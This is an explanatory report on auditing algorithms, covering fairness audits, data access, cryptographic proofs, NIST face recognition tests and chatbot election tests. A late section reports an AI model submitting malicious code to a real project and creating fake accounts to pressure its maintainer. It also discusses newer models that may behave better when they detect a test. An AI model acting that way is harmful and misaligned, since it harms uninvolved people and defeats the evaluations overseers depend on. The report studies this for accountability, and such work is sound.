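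An auditor may still reach the right conclusion from an estimate outside the interval, but some of these errors changed the conclusion. In the parole case, where the true gap was 7 points, 25% of samples of 500 people and more than 10% of samples of 1,000 indicated bias against the wrong race. Those figures probably overstate the risk for a single audit, because the researchers' repeated resampling and retraining added variation. Sampling error alone would reverse a gap of that size in only about 5% of samples of 500 and 1% of samples of 1,000.

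Removing variables is a form of data minimisation, the privacy-law principle that organisations should share no more than necessary. If the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records, it may give people different results from the ones they received. If the organisation supplies the original predictions, missing variables don't affect the comparison between groups, so an auditor who can't get every variable should ask for those predictions. Missing values were more misleading, because they made small disparities look larger and large ones look smaller.

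Synthetic data did the worst. It consists of records of invented people, generated by a program to have statistical patterns similar to those in real records. Zaccour and colleagues tried four such programs, and all four understated disparities. Data from one, PrivBayes, made the groups appear to be treated equally whatever the true disparity was. The researchers conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness audits, although a large consultancy and a European non-profit both recommend it for this purpose.

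Synthetic data might preserve a naturally occurring disparity somewhat better than these large artificial ones, but it also failed in the two cases the researchers hadn't altered. The study is optimistic in other respects, because it looked at one problem at a time, compared only two groups, and assumed the auditor knew everyone's race and the true outcomes. The researchers also warn that an organisation could hand over poor data to appear cooperative while hiding the disparities in its system.

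### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | How this version responds to inputs the auditor chooses, and whether changing one trait changes the result | How often such inputs occur, and why the system responds as it does |
| Code and training records | What the system predicts, and which checks its makers run | How the finished model treats real people |
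| Deployment records | What happened to the people the system judged | What caused a disparity, and how the system would treat people who haven't applied |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Training data and code can reveal bad decisions by a system's makers. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's code for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted posts that made people angry. An early audit of the code might have led someone to question that choice. But the same training data and code can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor has to test a particular model to know what it does. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse them when the company changes its model.

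Those are good reasons to require black-box access, but Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. A system may behave differently under test than in ordinary use. An employer may also use different settings or attract applicants unlike the ones the auditor invented.

Deployment records fill that gap. At pymetrics, they revealed adverse impact that the earlier code audit had not covered. But records can't isolate causes as well as black-box tests can, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. The records also leave out situations that haven't arisen yet, which an auditor with black-box access can test.

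An auditor could use a system's records to find a disparity, black-box tests with matched inputs to identify what triggers it, and the code to find out why, but few auditors get access to all three. If an auditor can have only one, the best choice depends on the claim. Black-box access suits the claim that a name affects a score, but checking whether an employer's tool rejects more Black applicants requires the employer's records.

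### Proving a property without revealing the model

Companies often refuse access because they want to keep their models secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the secret information behind it, offer a partial way around this. For example, a company could prove that its model's selection rates for two groups differ by less than five percentage points on a certain dataset, without revealing the model.

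The company first publishes a commitment, which is a string of characters calculated from the model. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the company can't later produce a different model that matches it. The company then does the fairness calculation and generates a proof that it used the committed model and calculated correctly. Anyone can check the proof, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing. If the company also proves that each later decision came from the committed model, it can't show auditors a fair model and use another one on applicants.

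The main obstacle has been how much computing this takes. Yadav and colleagues' system, FairProof, gives each customer a certificate of how large ε is for them. On a standard dataset of German loan applicants, each certificate took just over a minute to produce, and the neural networks were very small. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) took 343 seconds to prove a fairness property of a network with 47 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

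They did this without running the model on anyone. Suppose a tool's score is 2 × (years of experience) + 3 × (test mark), and group A averages half a year more experience than group B and 0.2 more on the test. Their average scores must then differ by 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, whoever the individual applicants are. Neural networks are more complicated, so Zhang and colleagues calculate a limit on the gap instead of its exact size, but they still need only the secret model and public statistics about the groups, such as census figures.

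This also avoids a weakness of earlier proofs, which held only for the dataset used. For example, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) has the company commit to a model and a dataset, and certifies the model's fairness on that dataset. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers any population that fits the statistics, but the people who apply to one employer may differ greatly from the census population.

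Their limit also applies to the groups' average outputs, and equal averages don't guarantee equal pass rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but with a cut-off of 0.7, nobody in the first group passes and half of the second group does.

Other proofs cover how a company built its model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one system that proves a company trained a simple type of model under a fairness constraint, without revealing the model or the data. For larger models, the time and memory a proof needs are still a problem, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that both depend heavily on the model's design. It proposes running the model on secure hardware that certifies which program ran and that nobody altered the result.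 This guarantee is weaker because everyone has to trust the hardware.

None of these methods helps an auditor choose which property to verify. FairProof's measure of similarity ignores traits such as race and gives every other trait equal weight, so it can treat two people as different because of where they live, even in a segregated city. The maker of the hospital software could in principle have published a proof that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. That proof would have been valid even though Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get into the programme.

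## How are scattered reports turned into standing tests?

A published audit describes one version of a system, and the maker may have replaced that version before anyone reads the results. The owner may also repair the system, withdraw it, dispute the finding or do nothing. Occasionally somebody sets up a standing test, which a single organization repeats under the same rules as new versions come out.

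### What owners do after a finding

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm. They built a timeline of each from news articles, court papers and other public documents, and sorted the events into six phases, which can repeat or overlap:

- Discovery: the public learns that the system exists or that it does harm.
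- Diagnosis: critics test the system's output or investigate how its owner designed it.
- Dissemination: critics spread the word through the press, protests or social media.
- Dialogue: the owner answers the critics, sometimes only after months or years.
- Decision: the owner repairs the system, keeps it unchanged or drops it, or a court or legislature bans it.
- Death: the owner stops using the system and may or may not compensate the people it harmed.

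The researchers counted the algorithm as abandoned in 24 of the 40 cases. That isn't a success rate, because they chose well-documented cases and counted a product as abandoned even if only one customer had dropped it. PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, counts as abandoned, but a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company changed its name to Geolitica. Another firm later bought some of Geolitica's technology and still maintains versions of it.

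Most owners who gave up an algorithm did so by choice. Oregon's human services department halted a four-year pilot of a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Court cases took years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut disabled people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

Fixing an algorithm can make the original audit obsolete. Several hundred US hospitals used Epic's software to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After outside researchers found flaws in the software, Epic changed the inputs and the outcome it predicted, and advised each hospital to train the model on data from its own patients. If hospitals follow that advice, auditors will have many models to test instead of one.

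The public learns even less when a company replies privately. Colin Madland, whose complaint about Zoom led him to notice Twitter's cropping, got a call with Zoom. He tweeted that it had gone well and that Zoom seemed serious about fixing the problem, but nobody else could tell what the company had promised to do.

Johnson and colleagues call large audits of a specific system "highly effective" at getting it abandoned. Their main example is *Gender Shades*, which many organisations cited when they paused the sale or use of face recognition. These citations are reasonable evidence that the audit helped. But few owners explained their decisions publicly, and an organisation can cite an audit to justify a decision it already wanted to make for other reasons.

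Dropping a system rarely helped the people it had already evaluated. The researchers know of no employer that went back to the résumés an abandoned tool had rejected. The British exam boards were an exception, replacing algorithm-assigned grades with teachers' assessments after protests in 2020.

### Who sorts the reports?

Johnson and colleagues found many of their cases in incident databases, which collect accounts of harm from AI systems. They read every entry posted before 2024 in the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and Not My AI, which covers Latin America. American cases were over-represented, so they also searched for cases from other countries.

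Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Editors check it and decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already listed, so that fifty articles about one wrongful arrest don't look like fifty arrests. This groups reports by event, but a tester needs them grouped by fault. Wrongful arrests in three cities are three incidents, even if they all come from one weakness in one product. Readers of the database have to decide for themselves that these incidents call for a test.

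Tools for user audits produce reports that are closer to tests, because users record the prompts they tried. In the *WeAudit* trial, students labelled their own reports but often submitted variations on the same worked examples, so someone would have had to merge these before counting the distinct faults. At Twitter's bias bounty, company staff sorted the reports. In both cases, a company could ignore even an excellent report.

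*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adapting coordinated disclosure from software security. A person who finds a flaw would fill in a standard form that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the problem. Companies would run programmes to receive these forms and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it may concern, since a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others.

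The company would still sort the reports about its own product and decide whether to add a test. A good argument for a central body is that it could more easily notice when five companies had received the same complaint. However, the scheme suits flaws that one person can reproduce, and a rejected job applicant can report only the rejection.

### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST, the US standards agency, runs the most complete standing test. Participation is voluntary and free for companies from any country, and NIST tests their face recognition software on photographs it keeps secret. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, stresses in the slides *Face Recognition* that the tests are not a certification.

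By keeping its photographs secret, NIST avoids a weakness of *Gender Shades*, whose benchmark anyone could rebuild. By 2020, a follow-up found no significant differences by sex or skin colour in the systems tested two years earlier, so that benchmark was of little further use for testing them. NIST also tests whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person, whereas *Gender Shades* tested how well it labelled faces as male or female.

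The software can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). It gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

To compare groups in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets one threshold for each product, at which the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then measures the rate separately for 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison uses two people from the same group, because the software is more likely to confuse people who resemble each other.

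The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the demographic results from March 2025. Among the ten most accurate products, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. False non-matches varied much less between groups. They depend more on photo quality, such as whether the lighting suits the person's skin.

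For the top product, the false match rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This figure is the least reliable, because dividing the worst of many groups by one of the best exaggerates the effect of chance, especially when the worst group is small. Mislabelled photographs also inflate it. If one woman appears in the records under two names, the software is right to match her photographs, but the test counts the match as false. The averages of 23, 4.6 and 2.9 are steadier because they combine many groups.

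The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation's researchers that in practice the company sees only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups. That could be true of its own product and customers, but nobody outside the company can check it. NIST's figures come from over a billion comparisons on many companies' software, so they are much better evidence about the industry.

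Because NIST repeats its tests, it can also track change over time. In 2019 it examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Accuracy has since improved a great deal. By 30 March 2026, the best product missed only one true match in 500 between mugshots, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. But the Federation found no steady improvement in the ratios between groups. Some leading developers had reduced them since 2018, while for others they had grown. In NIST's separate test of software that estimates age, disparities were falling among the newest products in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

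### From matching to searching

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but a shop looking for banned customers compares each face with a whole collection. If each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

where f is the false match rate and N is the number of photographs. Suppose the collection holds 1,000 people of the customer's own sex, age and region. With f at 0.00003, the chance that the software wrongly flags an innocent customer is about 3%. For a group whose f is 23 times as high, it is about 50%. NIST warns that some search software works differently, so it also tests searches directly.

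The risk of a false match also depends on whose photos are in the collection. Grother's slides include one product's results for men aged 20 to 35. The product falsely matched two men from Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men from Ghana about once in 1,550, but it almost never matched a Pole with a Ghanaian. A Ghanaian customer is therefore much more likely to be falsely matched if the shop's collection contains many West Africans. Amazon raised this point against the ACLU's test on members of Congress, suggesting that people of colour might have been over-represented among the mugshots. This is a fair objection to blaming the software alone, but it is much less reassuring as a defence of using the software, since real police collections may be unbalanced in the same way.

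### What the tests leave out

NIST's demographic tests use fairly good photographs, like those taken at a border. Police often have a frame from a security camera, and no large collection of such images exists with reliable names and demographic details. Accuracy drops even on images much better than those. The product that was best at matching mugshots missed one true match in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when it searched for people photographed at a kiosk.

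The tests also don't measure what people do with the software's results. In many investigations, police set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. As Grother points out, if the culprit isn't in the collection, this setting produces a false alarm every time. Avoiding a wrong identification then depends on a person rejecting all the candidates, and people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces.

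Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Police had run a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and arrested him without corroborating evidence. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although the footage showed a suspect who wasn't pregnant. An algorithm that scored better on NIST's tests might have avoided the bad match in either case, but a rule against relying on such matches might also have prevented the arrests.

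By March 2026, US police were known to have wrongfully arrested at least nine people, most of them Black, after face recognition errors. Nobody knows what share of searches lead to such arrests. A standing test of police use would need a record of every search, including the photograph, the candidates, what the officers did and whether they had the right person. NIST can't create those records by testing software.

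### Chatbots' answers to voters

Several groups tested chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections, and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the largest test. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the nonprofit's second interim report, which covers 151,872 answers that seven products gave about voting and 63 contested races. Accuracy differed substantially between products, and between questions in English and Spanish.

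An earlier test relied on expert judgement. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (AI Democracy Projects/Proof News, 2024), more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models. About half the answers were judged inaccurate by most of the raters. One answer was that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows.

The 2026 test has more than a thousand times as many answers, but its precision depends more on the number of questions. Suppose a test asks 50 questions 400 times each, and a chatbot always gets one question wrong and the others right. The error rate is 2%, and 20,000 answers make that figure look very exact. If the testers had replaced one of the easy questions with another that the chatbot always gets wrong, the rate would have been 4%.

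Testers also have to decide which version of a system to test. A developer interface, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model, is convenient for asking thousands of questions. But the public chatbot may add web search, hidden instructions or special safeguards for elections. A company can therefore object that the test missed its real product, much as Amazon objected to the ACLU's settings. Testers can best answer this objection by putting a sample of the same questions to both versions and publishing both error rates. If the rates differ, the public chatbot's rate is the one that matters to voters, though the other still matters to anyone who builds a voting guide on the model.

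The 2026 tests also can't easily replace one another. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated six models on four measures. States United's *AI and Elections* covered only ChatGPT and Google's AI, and found their answers incomplete and inconsistent even though accuracy was improving. Each group chose its own questions and standards, so the results can't show whether chatbots as a whole improved from one test to the next.

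A permanent test of chatbots' answers about voting would need one owner and a regularly updated answer key, because voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and change between elections. In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a recurring benchmark for chatbots. The title of its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that answers can change from day to day, which is a good reason to ask each question on more than one day.

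### Replaying an incident

A serious incident can also become a test if someone can recreate it. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it describes replaying the situation with details changed. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

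Changing one detail at a time, as in a correspondence study, gives evidence here against the explanation that the model attacked only because it took the target to be part of the exercise. The institute also ran the replay on newer Claude models, which attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested.

A newer model's lower attack rate in a replay is hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 40% of runs when it doesn't identify the situation as a test, and never when it does. If it identifies 20% of runs as tests, the overall attack rate is 32%. If a newer version identifies 70%, the rate falls to 12%, even though the model would be just as dangerous in a real situation that it took to be real. Reporting the attack rate separately for runs in which the model mentions a test would help, but a model may detect a test without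 mentioning it. Later models may also learn what the test looks like from replays that become public.

### Which audits lead to accountability?

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They looked for consequences such as a redesigned product, a recall, a change of company policy or a new law, and concluded that such impact is "fairly uncommon".

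Their account suggests one reason. An audit has to discover a harm, choose a standard, measure the system against it and then persuade somebody to act, but academics often treat measurement as the whole job. Outside auditors have no formal power over the company, may struggle to get data, and can face retaliation when they publish. Johnson and colleagues' cases fit this explanation, since owners often responded only after critics had attracted wide attention.

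The 341 studies come mostly from computing conferences. The search did not cover general journals such as *Science*, which published the study of the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness. That audit led to work with the maker on a fix, so the sample may leave out some of the most influential academic work. The sample also can't show what would have happened without an audit. A researcher would need to compare similar systems with and without one, measuring both before the audit. Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to *Gender Shades* came fairly close to this design, but *Gender Shades* had not tested the two comparison companies.

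Together, the two reviews suggest that an audit is more likely to change something when it names a product, reaches a wide public and concerns a system its owner can easily drop. A formula that a state uses to allocate home care is harder to drop than a standalone chatbot, because officials would need another way to allocate the care.

### Understanding without certainty

Judging an audit only by whether it changes a product may be too narrow. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, argue that an audit can "deepen a collective understanding" even if it gives no definite answer. They compare auditing an algorithm to testing a coin. Statistics can reveal whether the coin is biased, or whether the person tossing it is cheating, but not whether a coin toss is a fair way to make the decision.

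Microsoft and IBM accepted the results of *Gender Shades* and promised more accurate products, while critics of the police objected that accurate face recognition could make surveillance worse. Buolamwini later testified before Congress. An audit can start a debate even if nobody manages to carry it out. ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire in cities, raised fears of false alarms and excessive policing. Its maker resisted a full audit, and an independent one would have been dangerous and impractical. The attempt still led people to ask how much the makers of surveillance tools should have to disclose.

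The argument is persuasive about what statistics can't settle, but by its logic every inconclusive audit could count as a success. Publicity can also spread a mistaken belief, as the Apple Card complaints may have done. A stricter test is whether people end up with a more exact question than they started with. The COMPAS dispute meets that test. ProPublica and Northpointe never agreed on whether the scores were biased, but their disagreement led researchers to work out exactly why the two sides' measures conflict.
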